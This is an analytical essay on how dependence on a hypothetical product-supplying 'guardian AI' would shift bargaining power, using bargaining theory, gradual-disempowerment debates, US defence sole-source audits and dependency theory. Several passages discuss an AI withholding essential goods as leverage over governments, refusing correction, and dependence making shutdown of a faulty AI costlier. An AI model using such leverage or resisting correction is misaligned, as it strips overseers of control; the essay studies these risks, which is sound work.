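John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) gives the usual formula for how two parties divide the gains from a deal. Each first gets what it would have had without an agreement, and they share the rest equally. Suppose the deal is worth 100 in total, the supplier's fallback is 0 and the buyer's is d. The buyer gets

d + ½(100 − d)

A buyer whose alternative is worth 60 (d = 60) gets 80, and one whose alternative is worth 10 gets 55. If losing the supply would be disastrous, so that d is −100, the buyer gets 0 and the supplier takes the whole 100. The buyer's payoff can also be negative. At d = −300 it is −100, which means the buyer gives up everything the medicine was worth and something more, which might be money, a change in the law, or an agreement to stop inspecting the provider's plants.

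Ken Binmore, Ariel Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky treat outside options differently in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (1986). They model bargaining as a series of offers and counter-offers, and distinguish what a party receives while the talks continue from what it could get by leaving for good. If delay is the only thing that pushes the parties to agree, d in Nash's formula should be what they receive while the talks continue. An option to leave matters only when it is better than the deal the party would have got anyway.

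If both sides are equally impatient and get nothing during the talks, they split the 100 equally, unless the buyer can get more than 50 elsewhere. In that case, the supplier offers just enough to keep the buyer.

| Value of the buyer's alternative | Buyer's share if the alternative is d in Nash's formula | Buyer's share if it matters only as an option to leave |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 80 | 60 |
| 10 | 55 | 50 |
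| −100 | 0 | 50 |

In the last column, a very bad alternative does not weaken the buyer's position because neither side expects the buyer to take it. This holds only if the talks cannot collapse by accident. If they can, Binmore and colleagues find that Nash's formula should include the result of a collapse.

In a dispute over the medicine, the ministry can hold out for reasonable terms if deliveries continue or the warehouses are full. If deliveries stop and the stock has run out, people die during the negotiations, and the ministry is close to the result of 0. A 15-month stockpile would therefore protect buyers against breakdowns and also give them some bargaining power, but only in disputes that end within 15 months.

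### Power comes from one-sided need

The supplier may also lose something if the talks fail. If its fallback is f instead of 0, the buyer gets 50 + ½(d − f). When both sides face a loss of 100, the buyer gets 50 again, so a buyer with a lot to lose can still get fair terms if the supplier has just as much to lose.

Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) applied this idea to countries. In 1938 more than half of Bulgaria's trade was with Germany, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2 per cent of Germany's. Either government could have stopped the trade, but only Bulgaria would have suffered much, so only Germany gained influence from it. Hirschman later thought this too gloomy, and argued in a 1978 essay that a small country cares far more about ending its dependence than a large one does about preserving it, and that this difference in attention gives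 the small country a chance to escape. A guardian AI could attend to every country at once, so that chance would be smaller.

*Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), by the sociologist Richard Emerson, defines one party's power over another as the other's dependence on it. A party's dependence grows with how much it wants what the other controls, and shrinks with the number of other ways to get it. Emerson listed four ways for the weaker party to restore the balance: wanting the good less, finding another source, joining with others so that the stronger party has nobody else to turn to, and giving the stronger party something it values, such as status.

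People cannot easily want a life-saving medicine less, and they have no other source if the guardian AI releases only products and not the knowledge of how to make them. Workers can gain bargaining power by joining together because an employer needs somebody to do the work, but this would not work against a guardian that needed no workers or customers.

Even if an AI needed nothing else from people, they might keep control of something it did need, such as electricity or chips. This would lower f and improve their terms, but cutting the power would also stop the medicine, so the threat would be believable only if people could survive carrying it out. Patients might also sway a well-meaning AI by refusing medicine on terms they found unacceptable, since it would want them to live well and perhaps want their consent. This is weak leverage, because people could use it only by harming themselves,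 and it would not sway human directors who did not care.

### What keeps institutions responsive

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the argument from buyers and sellers to whole societies. They argue that governments and economies serve people both because people vote and choose what to buy, and because these institutions need people to do the work. Labour has received around 60 per cent of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI did all this work, governments might have much less reason to serve people, even if people could still vote.

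Their main precedent is the rentier state, which lives on oil or similar income instead of taxing its citizens. Such a government can ignore much of the population while buying the loyalty of the army and the elite. Products-only release could create something similar everywhere. A government that distributed medicines, machines and food supplied by a guardian would depend on the guardian, and its citizens would depend on the government. Redistribution would not solve this because, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, a state that becomes the main distributor of wealth made by AI gains leverage over the people who receive it.

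*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes, accepts that ordinary citizens could lose influence but doubts that everyone would, because people would still own the capital and could tax whatever the AIs earned. If alignment had been solved, the few dozen people running the leading states and companies would also have truthful AI advisers to warn them that they were losing control. The notes estimate that all humans losing power despite technical alignment is about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of human power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. They also argue that people could respond to a slow problem as it emerged, and that handing decisions to aligned AI could turn out very well because humans are selfish and often incompetent.

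A comment on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, written on behalf of the paper's authors, replies that even perfectly loyal AI representatives might fail to stop their owners from racing each other. The commenter is unsure, and thinks it depends on whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone becomes smarter together. A single guardian would have no rival AIs to race against, which weakens this part of the case but not the part about need. The critics think a few people are more likely to end up holding the power, but a patient's fallback is equally bad whether an AI or a dozen officials decide on the delivery.

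Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios describe only the feedback that makes matters worse and leave out conflict, although societies notice what is happening to them, organise and push back. Resistance seems likely while people are still deciding whether to rely on a guardian. Once they rely on it, a movement to end the arrangement would have to explain how its supporters would get medicine without the guardian.

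### Would an aligned provider bargain at all?

The obvious objection to all these models is that an aligned guardian would not bargain. It would have no use for profit and would give people the medicine because they needed it. To see how much this helps, suppose the provider in the bargaining example divides the 100 itself, valuing each unit it keeps at 1 and each unit people receive at w. If w is above 1, it gives people everything, whatever their fallback is.

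If w falls below 1, the provider keeps as much as it can and leaves people with only their fallback, which is 60 for those with a good alternative and −100 for those who cannot do without the supply. The first group loses 40 and the second loses 200. If the chance of this happening is 1 per cent, a good alternative reduces the expected loss by 1.6, so it is worth giving up anything less than 1.6 to keep it. Someone certain that the provider's goodwill would last would give up nothing. The objection is therefore sound under that assumption, but it makes people's whole position depend on w, which they cannot influence.

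Even a kind provider might sometimes bargain. A guardian exists to prevent dangerous research. If a government opened a laboratory that might create a plague, the guardian could threaten to withhold components until the laboratory closed, which might save millions of lives. It would be bargaining on behalf of humanity against one part of it. Citizens of that country could not tell a justified threat from a mistaken one, and would have little choice about giving in.

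The people directing the AI might bargain for worse reasons. If it did whatever they ordered, they could press their demands on everybody else without needing officials and soldiers, who have sometimes refused to carry out such orders. Its designers could build it to refuse illegitimate orders, but it might then also refuse legitimate ones, including attempts to correct a fault in it. The designers would need a way to make it resist extortion while still accepting correction, which benevolence alone does not provide.

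### Being at a kind master's mercy

Sparrow, following Pettit, argues that a superintelligence that could interfere with people at will would dominate them even if it never interfered. *Digital Domination* (2025) also applies Pettit's account to AI and proposes antipower as the remedy, meaning a reciprocal power over whoever has power over you.

Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) argues that withholding a good can be interference, as when a pharmacist will sell an urgently needed medicine only on extortionate terms. A guardian's customers would be permanently exposed to this kind of interference.

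Voters and courts can give people antipower against a government. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) doubts that similar remedies would work against a superintelligence. People can oversee and overrule a powerful public body because they are roughly as capable as the officials who run it. When a gap in ability causes the domination, replacing officials or rewriting mandates does not close that gap. People would need a practical power to override a system more capable than they are, and the paper concludes that new theory is needed to work out what such control could mean.

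Luck (2024) replies to Sparrow in *Freedom, AI and God*, arguing that the same reasoning would count against wanting God to exist. A perfectly good God would also have the power to interfere, and nobody could vote God out. Anyone who would welcome such a God must reject some step in the argument. Luck also quotes Pettit's own remark that perhaps only "god-like creatures, machine-like creatures, or whatever" could sustain an ideal republic.

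The comparison is effective against anyone who thinks domination outweighs everything else, but less so against the view that domination is one harm among several. Pettit's account in *Domination and Subordination* (2026) leaves room for the second view, because it describes any degree of domination as reducing freedom to some extent. A person could accept that a guardian would make people less free and still choose it if the alternative were a plague. That person would still have a reason to prefer an arrangement with some antipower, provided it was about as safe.

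Pettit's essay responds to a challenge from Niko Kolodny, whose *The Pecking Order* (2023) traces much of what is wrong in such cases to being subordinated to another person. On Kolodny's view, it would matter a great deal whether people controlled the guardian. Someone kept alive only as long as an official chooses has a complaint against the official, but it is less clear that someone kept alive by a machine that no human controls has the same complaint, unless the machine also counts as a person.

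### Switching off a provider that people need

Dependence also makes it harder to justify switching off a faulty AI. Sienicki and Sienicki list human dependence among the reasons why an off switch may not be enough. Suppose a faulty guardian would eventually kill a billion people unless it was switched off. If people could get their essentials elsewhere, and a shutdown killed 10 million people, switching it off would save lives on average whenever the chance of a fault was above 1 per cent. If they depended on the guardian, and a shutdown killed 400 million, the chance would have to be above 40 per cent. These figures are invented, but the threshold always rises in proportion to the number of deaths a shutdown would cause.

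The more people rely on the AI, the longer its overseers will reasonably wait before acting on their suspicions, even if the AI never resists. An AI with sound judgement might honestly warn them that a shutdown would kill hundreds of millions of people. Because an AI with faulty judgement might give the same warning, the overseers would have trouble telling which one they had.

Engineers may be able to correct a system without cutting off the supply of goods. They could keep simple production machinery running while they examined the part that makes decisions, or shut everything down for a few months if stocks would last that long. Both methods would greatly reduce the harm done by acting on a suspicion. They would work less well the more often the guardian had to solve new problems to keep production going. They would fail if the stocks ran out before the repair was finished, or if the overseers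 concluded that they could never safely turn the guardian back on.

### Why a monopolist might create its own competitor

A supplier can sometimes gain by giving up its monopoly. In *Second-Sourcing as a Commitment*, Farrell and Gallini (1988) consider a new product that customers must spend money preparing to use. Once they have spent it, the monopolist can raise its price, and it cannot convincingly promise not to. Customers who expect this may stay away. By arranging for a competitor to enter later, the monopolist makes low future prices believable, and more customers are willing to adopt the product.

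Suppose a machine is worth 50 a year to its user for two years, costs 10 a year to supply, and costs the user 70 to prepare for. In the second year a monopolist will charge 50, leaving the user no gain. The user would therefore accept the machine in the first year only if paid 20. The monopolist won't offer that, because people could take the money without preparing to use the machine, so there is no sale. If a second supplier will bring the second-year price down to 10, the user expects to gain 40 that year and will pay up to 20 in the first. The monopolist then makes a profit of 10 instead of nothing.

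If preparation costs were 30, the monopolist would not need a competitor. It could charge 20 in the first year and 50 in the second, and keep the whole gain of 50. This agrees with Farrell and Gallini's finding that the commitment is valuable when setup costs are large, but that the monopolist can typically earn as much without it when those costs are small.

The incentive depends on customers being able to refuse. A guardian offering the only cure for a fatal disease would not need to reassure anyone, because patients would take the medicine even if they feared worse terms next year. People would have the most influence before they depended on the guardian, while they still had their own laboratories and could decline to close them. A selfish provider, or the people directing a well-meaning one, would then have a reason to accept a second source to win their trust. The second source would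 need to know how to make the goods, so for hazardous goods the guardian could create a competitor only by sharing the knowledge that products-only release is meant to keep secret.

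## Records of sole-source military purchasing

Fighter aircraft and submarines stay in service for decades, and armed forces often have only one supplier for the parts that keep them working. The American government audits these purchases and publishes many of the results, which show what a buyer pays and how long it waits without a second supplier.

### How armed forces end up with one supplier

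The US Department of Defense usually starts with several bidders and loses them over time. According to its *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022), the number of main US aerospace and defence contractors fell from 51 to 5 during the 1990s. The number of American companies making major types of weapon also fell.

| Type of weapon | 1990 | 1998 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical missiles | 13 | 3 | 3 |
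| Fixed-wing aircraft | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Surface ships | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Satellites | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Tracked combat vehicles | 3 | 2 | 1 |

These counts are rough. The 2020 list of satellite makers includes Hughes, whose satellite business Boeing had bought in 2000, and a similar list of launch companies leaves out SpaceX, which was already launching military satellites.

Companies merged fastest when military budgets were falling. Long gaps between programmes also drove firms out of the market, because a company that loses the contract for a new aircraft may wait many years for the next one and cannot afford to keep its designers until then.

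Competition has survived mainly where the department can easily replace a supplier. It can find another firm to mow the grass at a base much more easily than one to build a submarine. About 90 per cent of its contracts have two or more bidders, but those contracts make up only 50 to 60 per cent of its spending. For major weapons and equipment, the share of spending is 15 to 40 per cent.

Missing technical data can also tie the department to a supplier. A company that develops a component with its own money can usually restrict who sees the detailed drawings. The government may have paid for most of a system and still lack the data for a few components, a situation officials call "Swiss cheese" data rights. Those gaps can be enough to stop it from hiring another firm to maintain the whole system.

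In *Weapon System Sustainment* (2025), the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, describes a Pentagon survey of more than 200 weapon programmes already in service. Half of the programmes that replied lacked data or rights they needed to hold a competition or do their own maintenance, and most of those had been unable to solve the problem.

A rival supplier that is willing to make a part and has the right drawings must still prove that its version is safe. If the military buys only a few dozen of the part at a time, the testing can cost more than the military would ever save by switching to a cheaper supplier.

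In all these cases, several firms once understood the technology, and the buyer could have kept a second supplier in business if it had paid enough. A guardian AI would start with the monopoly that these programmes reached gradually.

### What a sole supplier can charge

TransDigm buys makers of specialised aircraft parts and earns most of its revenue from products that nobody else makes. It sets prices by what customers will pay, regardless of what each part costs to produce. The Defense Department's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (DoD OIG), has repeatedly audited the company's sales to the military.

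DoD OIG's *Review of Parts Purchased From TransDigm Group, Inc* (2019) examined 47 parts that the military bought on 113 contracts between January 2015 and January 2017. Auditors obtained the company's own cost figures and treated any profit above 15 per cent as excessive. Profit was 11 per cent on one contract and ranged from 17 to 4,451 per cent on the other 112. Of the $26.2 million that the military paid on those 112 contracts, $16.1 million was excess profit.

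DoD OIG's *Audit of the Business Model for TransDigm Group Inc* (2021) covered 107 parts on 153 later contracts and found at least another $20.8 million in excess profit. Of the 46 parts with enough sales history to compare prices before and after TransDigm took over the manufacturer, 44 cost more at the next purchase. The price of one battery charger had been rising by 2.3 per cent a year, but rose by 60.4 per cent in the first year after the takeover. The auditors did not adjust for the cost of materials or other changes, so the takeovers may not explain all of the increases.

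Most of the purchasing officers had followed the rules. They compared the price with earlier prices, which were already inflated, or with rival bids from dealers who planned to buy the part from TransDigm and resell it. When they asked for cost figures on 16 of the contracts in the first audit, TransDigm refused 15 times. The law at the time required it to disclose its costs only on contracts above $750,000. Several officers then paid because they needed the part urgently. The one contract with a reasonable profit was also the only one for which an officer had used cost data.

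TransDigm (2021) replied that the audit had found no wrongdoing and had used arbitrary standards. The objection to the standards has merit, because the auditors took their 15 per cent limit from rules for research contracts, and the sample included no contracts of that kind. But the choice of limit makes little difference. If the auditors in 2019 had allowed a profit of 30 per cent, the excess would still have been about $14.8 million.

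Members of Congress asked for both audits because they already suspected overcharging, so the figures do not show what a typical sole supplier charges. DoD OIG (2019) did tell Congress that the problem extended beyond TransDigm. However, the Department of Defense acknowledges that studies have found no strong link between mergers among contractors and the prices of whole weapon programmes. One possible reason is that large contracts usually come with cost data and attract far more scrutiny than small orders, such as one for 25 latches.

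TransDigm refunded the $16.1 million. The second time, the Pentagon sent 31 letters asking for refunds in January 2022. About three months later it had received nothing, and a spokesperson quoted in BNN Bloomberg's *Pentagon Contractor Accused of Overcharges Is Pursued by Lawmakers* said the department could not compel the company to pay. Pentagon officials had also proposed two changes to the law on cost data, but Congress left both out of that year's defence act.

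The Pentagon had less leverage than its size suggests. At 13 of the 19 TransDigm businesses in the second audit, direct sales to the department made up around a tenth of revenue or less. The company could lose an order without much harm, while the military risked having to ground aircraft. Hirschman described the same one-sided dependence between Germany and Bulgaria.

The audits also suggest that a sole supplier's customers can have trouble even recognising a bad deal. The inspector general could eventually obtain the company's accounts and compare them with ordinary industrial costs, but a health ministry buying from a guardian would have no similar product for comparison.

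### Waiting for repairs

In a 2025 audit of five weapon systems, GAO found that all of them depended on particular companies for some maintenance because the military lacked the necessary data or the right to use it. For over a decade the Navy has failed to obtain the rights to radio-frequency cables for its F/A-18 fighters. Officials considered copying the cables or buying a large stock, decided both would cost too much, and now take cables from aircraft that are already grounded.

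On a Littoral Combat Ship, a small warship, a repair contractor would not replace a broken crane motor unless the original manufacturer was present. The crew waited two and a half weeks, which shipyard officials considered quick. The manufacturers also take jobs in the order they arrive, so the Navy cannot have its most urgent ship repaired first.

The F-35 fighter shows how such problems can affect a whole fleet. Its maintainers need contractors' help to repair serious corrosion, and there are too few contractors. GAO's *F-35 Aircraft* (2023) reported that more than 10,000 components were waiting for repair. According to GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026), the share of the fleet able to fly at least one type of mission fell from 67 per cent in 2021 to 44 per cent in 2025, and the share able to fly every type fell from 38 to 25 per cent.

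Missing data is only one cause of this decline. The services also bought too few spare parts and were late to set up their own repair depots, and some suppliers cannot make parts fast enough. GAO does not estimate how much of the loss comes from each cause. It chose the five systems in the 2025 audit because they had known data problems. Its findings show that missing data delays repairs, but they don't give the average delay.

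Since 2020 the Pentagon has paid its F-35 contractor hundreds of millions of dollars in incentives to improve readiness, but readiness has fallen. GAO blames this partly on fees the contractor could earn even when it performed below the services' requirements. A new plan would add $13.7 billion in spending by 2031, about half of it on spare parts and repair materials, but GAO warns that the plan does not address access to technical data. In 2014 GAO first recommended a strategy for obtaining the F-35's data, and the programme released one in July 2025.

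Buyers got much better data rights when they asked for them before committing to a supplier. In choosing a new gun system for its Stryker armoured vehicle, the Army gave higher marks to bidders who offered more data rights, and it obtained a complete set of drawings. It had never managed to get unlimited rights for the vehicle itself, and in 2024 it gave the original manufacturer a five-year support contract worth about $534 million, without competition. As in Farrell and Gallini's model, a supplier had reason to give up its monopoly only while the customer could still refuse to buy.

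Without the drawings, mechanics can still take parts from one aircraft to repair another, and engineers can disassemble a part and copy it if that is worth the expense. A guardian AI that released only products would have to prevent such copying wherever a product revealed something dangerous. Hospitals could still move components between medicine factories, but all the factories would be using up the same shrinking stock.

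### The loss of a rocket fuel plant

In the 1980s nearly every American solid-fuel missile, as well as the space shuttle's booster rockets, needed ammonium perchlorate, which supplies the oxygen to burn the fuel. Two companies, Pacific Engineering (PEPCON) and Kerr-McGee, made about 90 per cent of the supply outside the communist countries. Both had built their plants in Henderson, Nevada, where electricity was cheap and the air was dry. On 4 May 1988 a fire, which local fire officials traced to a welder's spark, set off explosions that destroyed the PEPCON plant and killed two people.

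Kerr-McGee's plant, only a mile away, survived, but inspectors found safety violations there similar to PEPCON's, and the company stopped production to deal with them. The Los Angeles Times' *Production of Rocket Chemical Resumes* reported that the plant restarted after five weeks. During those weeks the United States produced none of the chemical, even though it had two suppliers. The second plant protected the country against the fire but not against the weaknesses that both plants shared.

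Stocks covered the gap in supply. GAO's *Solid Rocket Motors* (1988) records an inventory of 24 million pounds, nearly six months of production at the pre-explosion rate. A committee of military and space officials rationed what was left. Users asked for 38.8 million pounds for 1988 and received 28.5 million. NASA got everything it requested, while the Army got 5.7 million of the 9.3 million pounds it requested. The committee expected no serious harm to major programmes, but it warned of a shortage of up to 14 million pounds in 1989 if PEPCON did not reopen. The timing also helped, because the shuttle, the largest user, did not fly between the Challenger disaster in January 1986 and September 1988.

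Banks would not lend PEPCON the money to rebuild without a government guarantee, which the government refused. Instead, the government agreed to pay a surcharge on each pound of the chemical until the company had recovered its investment, and it offered Kerr-McGee similar terms. An official quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Aid New Rocket Fuel Plant* put the cost of two new plants at about $95 million. PEPCON's replacement plant opened in Utah in 1989, so the lost capacity took roughly a year to restore.

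If the explosion had destroyed both plants, the stock would have run out about half a year before a new plant opened, unless users had cut back sharply. That gap is still much shorter than the one patients in the medicine example would face. PEPCON's engineers knew how to make the chemical and needed only money, a site and time to build.

Demand fell after the Cold War, and the country lost its second source in 1998 when PEPCON's parent company bought Kerr-McGee's perchlorate business. DoD OIG's *Audit of Purchases of Ammonium Perchlorate Through Subcontracts* (2020) covers purchases from "a Single Department of Defense-Approved Domestic Supplier". It records that when the auditors asked the Pentagon's industrial policy office to look for alternatives, the office's head suggested that they ask the programmes that used the chemical instead. Thirty-two years after the explosion, the country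 had fewer suppliers than on the day it happened, and officials still disagreed about who should look for another.

### Two engines for one fighter

The best-known success from adding a second supplier is the US Air Force's fighter engine competition in the 1980s. Pratt & Whitney was the only maker of engines for the F-15 and F-16. Its F100 engine had problems with stalling and wore out sooner than the Air Force had hoped, and officials thought the company was slow to fix these problems. The Air Force therefore paid General Electric to adapt an engine it had developed for a bomber. In February 1984 the Air Force gave General Electric about three quarters of the first order and Pratt & Whitney the rest, and for several years after that it made the two companies compete for each year's purchases.

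GAO told Congress in 2007 that the first four years of competition had saved about 21 per cent of the engines' lifetime cost, according to Air Force figures. Officials also said competition had made the engines more reliable and the suppliers more attentive. The savings figure is uncertain because it compares actual prices with an estimate of what Pratt & Whitney would have charged without a rival. General Electric also already had a suitable engine core, so the Air Force avoided much of the expense of creating a competitor from scratch.

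That expense was the main issue when Congress and the Pentagon argued about a second engine for the F-35. Pratt & Whitney made the first, and General Electric and Rolls-Royce were developing an alternative. GAO estimated in 2007 that competition would require a further $3.6 billion to $4.5 billion, and that savings of 10.3 to 12.3 per cent would repay it. Given the F-16's history, GAO considered savings on that scale reasonable to expect. By 2010 the Pentagon put the remaining cost at $2.9 billion and argued that the savings were too uncertain to justify it. It cancelled the engine in 2011, after the government had spent about $3 billion on it, so neither forecast was tested.

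Every F-35 uses the same type of engine, so one engine fault can ground the whole fleet. In July 2014 the Pentagon grounded every F-35 after one engine caught fire. According to GAO, the contractor was also late delivering all 123 engines due in 2024. A second type of engine from another maker would probably have kept part of the fleet flying in 2014. It might have helped less with the late deliveries, since rival engine makers can depend on the same suppliers of castings and metals.

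Pratt & Whitney never had to give its designs to General Electric, which had its own engineers and produced a different engine for the same aircraft. Having two designs also made it less likely that one fault would disable both engines. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a second source without spreading dangerous knowledge from the first. But it worked because General Electric already knew how to build jet engines, and under products-only release no human company would have the equivalent knowledge.

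### A supplier that keeps some control

The manufacturer of an aircraft latch has no say in what the aircraft does. AI companies can keep much more influence over what they sell, because they train and update their models and set rules for their use. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a dispute over this influence.

In October 2026, the technology news site The Next Web reported that the dispute began when Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government would accept no restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

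According to a November 2026 summary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

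Anthropic meant its conditions to prevent harmful uses of a powerful product, and many people would want a benevolent guardian to impose similar ones. The government feared relying on a system whose maker might change or limit it at a critical moment. A guardian AI would give its customers both reasons to worry. It would have far more influence over its products than Anthropic has over Claude, and the better it prevented misuse, the less any government could count on getting what it ordered.

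The Pentagon could reject Anthropic's terms because other companies sell capable models. It is also part of a government with powers that few customers have. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic temporarily withdraw two models. In dealing with the Pentagon's other suppliers, the government can block a merger, change the law on cost data or pay for a rival's factory. In an extreme case, Congress could nationalise a plant.

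Few of those powers would help much against a guardian. Seizing the medicine factories would not secure their components, and a court order would produce no medicine if the provider refused to obey. Even with legal authority, money and engineers who understood the technology, the American military paid several times the cost of some parts and waited years for the data it needed to repair its own aircraft.

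## Technological dependence in developing countries

The American military has its own engineers, and most of its suppliers have to obey American law. Poorer countries that import technology have often had neither advantage. Since the 1940s, economists and sociologists have argued about whether these imports help such countries grow or keep them subordinate to their suppliers. The experience of these countries is the closest large-scale precedent for humanity relying on an AI for its most advanced technology, and some of them escaped their dependence.

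### Paying for machines with raw materials

The earliest argument was about prices. In the late 1940s Hans Singer, an economist at the United Nations, studied the terms of trade, meaning the price of a country's exports relative to its imports. He found that raw materials had been losing value against manufactured goods for decades. Raúl Prebisch, an Argentine economist working for the UN in Chile, made this finding the basis of a theory of Latin American development. Toye and Toye (2003) conclude in *The Origins and Interpretation of the Prebisch-Singer Thesis* that Prebisch took the finding entirely from Singer.

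*The Economic Development of Latin America and its principal problems* (Prebisch, 1950) used British trade figures to calculate that a given quantity of raw materials bought only 63 per cent as many manufactured goods in the 1930s as in the 1860s. Productivity seemed to have grown faster in industry than in farming and mining, so manufactured goods should have become cheaper relative to raw materials.

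Prebisch gave an example of how the opposite could happen. Suppose productivity rises by 20 per cent in farming and mining and by 60 per cent in industry, and the two sectors each contribute half the value of finished goods. If prices fall in line with costs, both groups can buy 40 per cent more finished goods. But if incomes rise by 80 per cent in industry and by only 20 per cent in farming and mining, industrial producers can buy 68 per cent more and the others only 12 per cent more. Prebisch thought this happened because industrial workers won pay rises in booms and resisted cuts in slumps, while unorganised workers on farms and in mines could not. According to *Terms of Trade and North-South Relations* (Keller, 2026), Singer's explanation was that people spend a smaller share of their income on raw materials as they get richer.

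Economists still dispute whether commodity prices generally decline relative to those of manufactured goods. *The Prebisch-Singer Hypothesis* (Harvey, Kellard and colleagues, 2010) examined 25 commodities over four centuries and found a significant downward trend in 11 of them, in some cases for only part of the period. Prebisch acknowledged that the British figures ignored improvements in quality. A machine bought in 1935 might do far more than one bought in 1865.

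Between 1962 and 2025 the price of mining exports rose by 500 per cent, while prices in the world economy as a whole rose by 700 per cent. Fuel prices rose much faster, mainly because of the oil shocks of the 1970s, when the exporting states in OPEC took control of prices from the oil companies. Keller estimates that if mining prices had followed fuel prices, sub-Saharan Africa would now have net foreign wealth of 1,400 per cent of its GDP, instead of net debts of 43 per cent. But Keller's simulation holds everything else fixed, so buyers never respond to higher prices by using less copper or switching to another metal. The potential gains were large, but probably smaller than this estimate.

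### Dependency theory

In the 1960s a group of mostly Latin American writers, who became known as dependency theorists, turned from prices to who controlled production. *Consumption of Dependency Theory in the United States* recounts that some of this work came from Prebisch's own UN commission. The theorists disagreed about how much harm dependence did.

*The Structure of Dependence* (Dos Santos, 1970) takes one of the bleakest positions. It calls countries dependent if they can expand only as a reflection of growth elsewhere, while dominant countries can sustain their own growth. This definition describes whole economies, so it is much broader than reliance on one irreplaceable good.

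On this account, dependence after the Second World War was mainly technological. Countries that built factories remained dependent because foreign companies held the patents on machinery and processed materials. These companies charged royalties or, more often, brought the machines in as their own investments, including some that were outdated at home. The countries also had to keep their old mines and plantations going to earn foreign currency for industrial inputs.

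Dos Santos supports this with figures for American companies in Latin America. Between 1946 and 1967 they brought in $5.4 billion of new capital and sent home $14.8 billion in profits, or about $2.70 for every dollar brought in. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because any successful investment eventually pays out more than its owners put in. Each year the companies sent home profits worth about 10 per cent of the value of their investments, and the host countries may still have gained more than they paid.

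Fernando Henrique Cardoso and Enzo Faletto's *Dependency and Development in Latin America* (1969) argues, more moderately, that dependence shapes a country's development without preventing it, and that the outcome depends heavily on alliances between foreign companies, local business, the state and workers. A dependent country might industrialise quickly while foreigners still make the main decisions about technology.

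Rapid growth in a dependent country is therefore evidence against Dos Santos but not against Cardoso and Faletto. Their view is harder to test because it allows for so many outcomes. It also more closely matches the situation under a guardian AI, where people could become much richer without gaining any control over the technology that enriched them.

### What drug companies charged their own subsidiaries

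The best-known measurements of what dependent buyers paid come from Constantine Vaitsos, an economist who advised the Andean Pact, a trade bloc of Bolivia, Chile, Colombia, Ecuador and Peru. Many factories in these countries belonged to foreign companies and bought their ingredients or components from the parent firm. Vaitsos compared the prices they paid with prices for the same goods on other markets:

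overpricing = 100 × (price paid − world price) ÷ world price

UNCTAD's *Policies relating to technology of the countries of the Andean Pact* (1971) reports overpricing of 155 per cent in Colombia. At that rate, an ingredient with a world price of $100 would cost $255.

| Industry | Foreign-owned firms | Colombian-owned firms |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmaceuticals | 155% | 19% |
| Rubber | 40% | 0% |
| Chemicals | 20–25% (not separated by owner) | |
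| Electronics | 6–69% (not separated by owner) | |

In *Bargaining and the Distribution of Returns in the Purchase of Technology*, Vaitsos extrapolated from a sample of drug imports to estimate that Colombia overpaid by nearly $20 million in 1968. In the sample, 82.6 per cent of what the parent companies earned from their subsidiaries came from overpricing, 14 per cent from royalties and only 3.4 per cent from declared profits, so a tax inspector who looked only at declared profits would have missed almost all of those earnings.

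The method works only for standard products sold in several markets. It also compares prices with other prices rather than with costs, so it cannot show how much profit the parent company made. A low price elsewhere might have come from a firm that copied a drug without paying for any of the research.

Firms that imported technology but were not foreign-owned overpaid much less. In a small sample of drug firms in Chile in Vaitsos (1973), 10 of the 19 foreign-owned firms paid more than double the world price, compared with 2 of the 20 Chilean-owned ones. Most of the overpricing therefore seems to have come from parent companies moving profits out of the country rather than from buying foreign technology itself.

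In the Andean contracts that UNCTAD describes, 92 per cent of those signed by locally owned firms prohibited exports of goods made with the technology. More than two thirds of the contracts from four countries required the buyer to get materials or equipment from the technology's supplier.

Vaitsos attributed such terms to the difference in what the two sides would lose without a deal. A company can share existing technology at almost no cost, while the buyer might have to spend millions to develop an alternative, so bargaining power alone decides the price between those two amounts. Buyers are also at a disadvantage because the information they need to judge a technology is often the technology itself. But Vaitsos thought most of the technology that developing countries needed was available from several suppliers, if buyers knew where to look.

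Governments could win better terms with modest expertise. From 1967 to 1971 a Colombian committee reviewed 395 technology contracts, rejected 61 and reduced royalties by about 40 per cent, or $8 million a year. None of its five members in 1968 had studied finance beyond a couple of basic accounting courses. The committee had leverage because it could keep companies out of the Colombian market. Some of the savings may not have been real, since a parent company could make up for lower royalties by charging more for ingredients.

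Vaitsos also noticed that a supplier's bargaining power tends to fade. A buyer that has mastered a technology cannot easily lose it, so a supplier with no patent and no ownership stake has little bargaining power left.

### Technology designed for other people's conditions

In *Technology and Underdevelopment* (1977), Frances Stewart examined whether technology from rich countries suited the people using it in poor ones, whereas Prebisch had focused on who gained from trade and Dos Santos on who controlled production. Engineers in rich countries design for high wages, large markets and well-off customers. Even if prices were fair, a poor country that built the same factory might create few jobs and make goods that most local people could not afford.

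Researchers can test this in agriculture because crops face different pests in different places. In *Inappropriate Technology*, Moscona and Sastry (2022) measured how much each crop's pests and diseases differ between countries, then examined whether larger differences were associated with less transfer of new plant varieties and lower production.

Research was heavily concentrated on the pests of rich countries. Moscona (2023) reports an average of 57.2 patents worldwide for each pest or disease found in the United States, and 11.1 for each one not found there. The average was 42.1 for those found only in the United States, 1.9 for those found only in India and 1.0 for those found only in Brazil.

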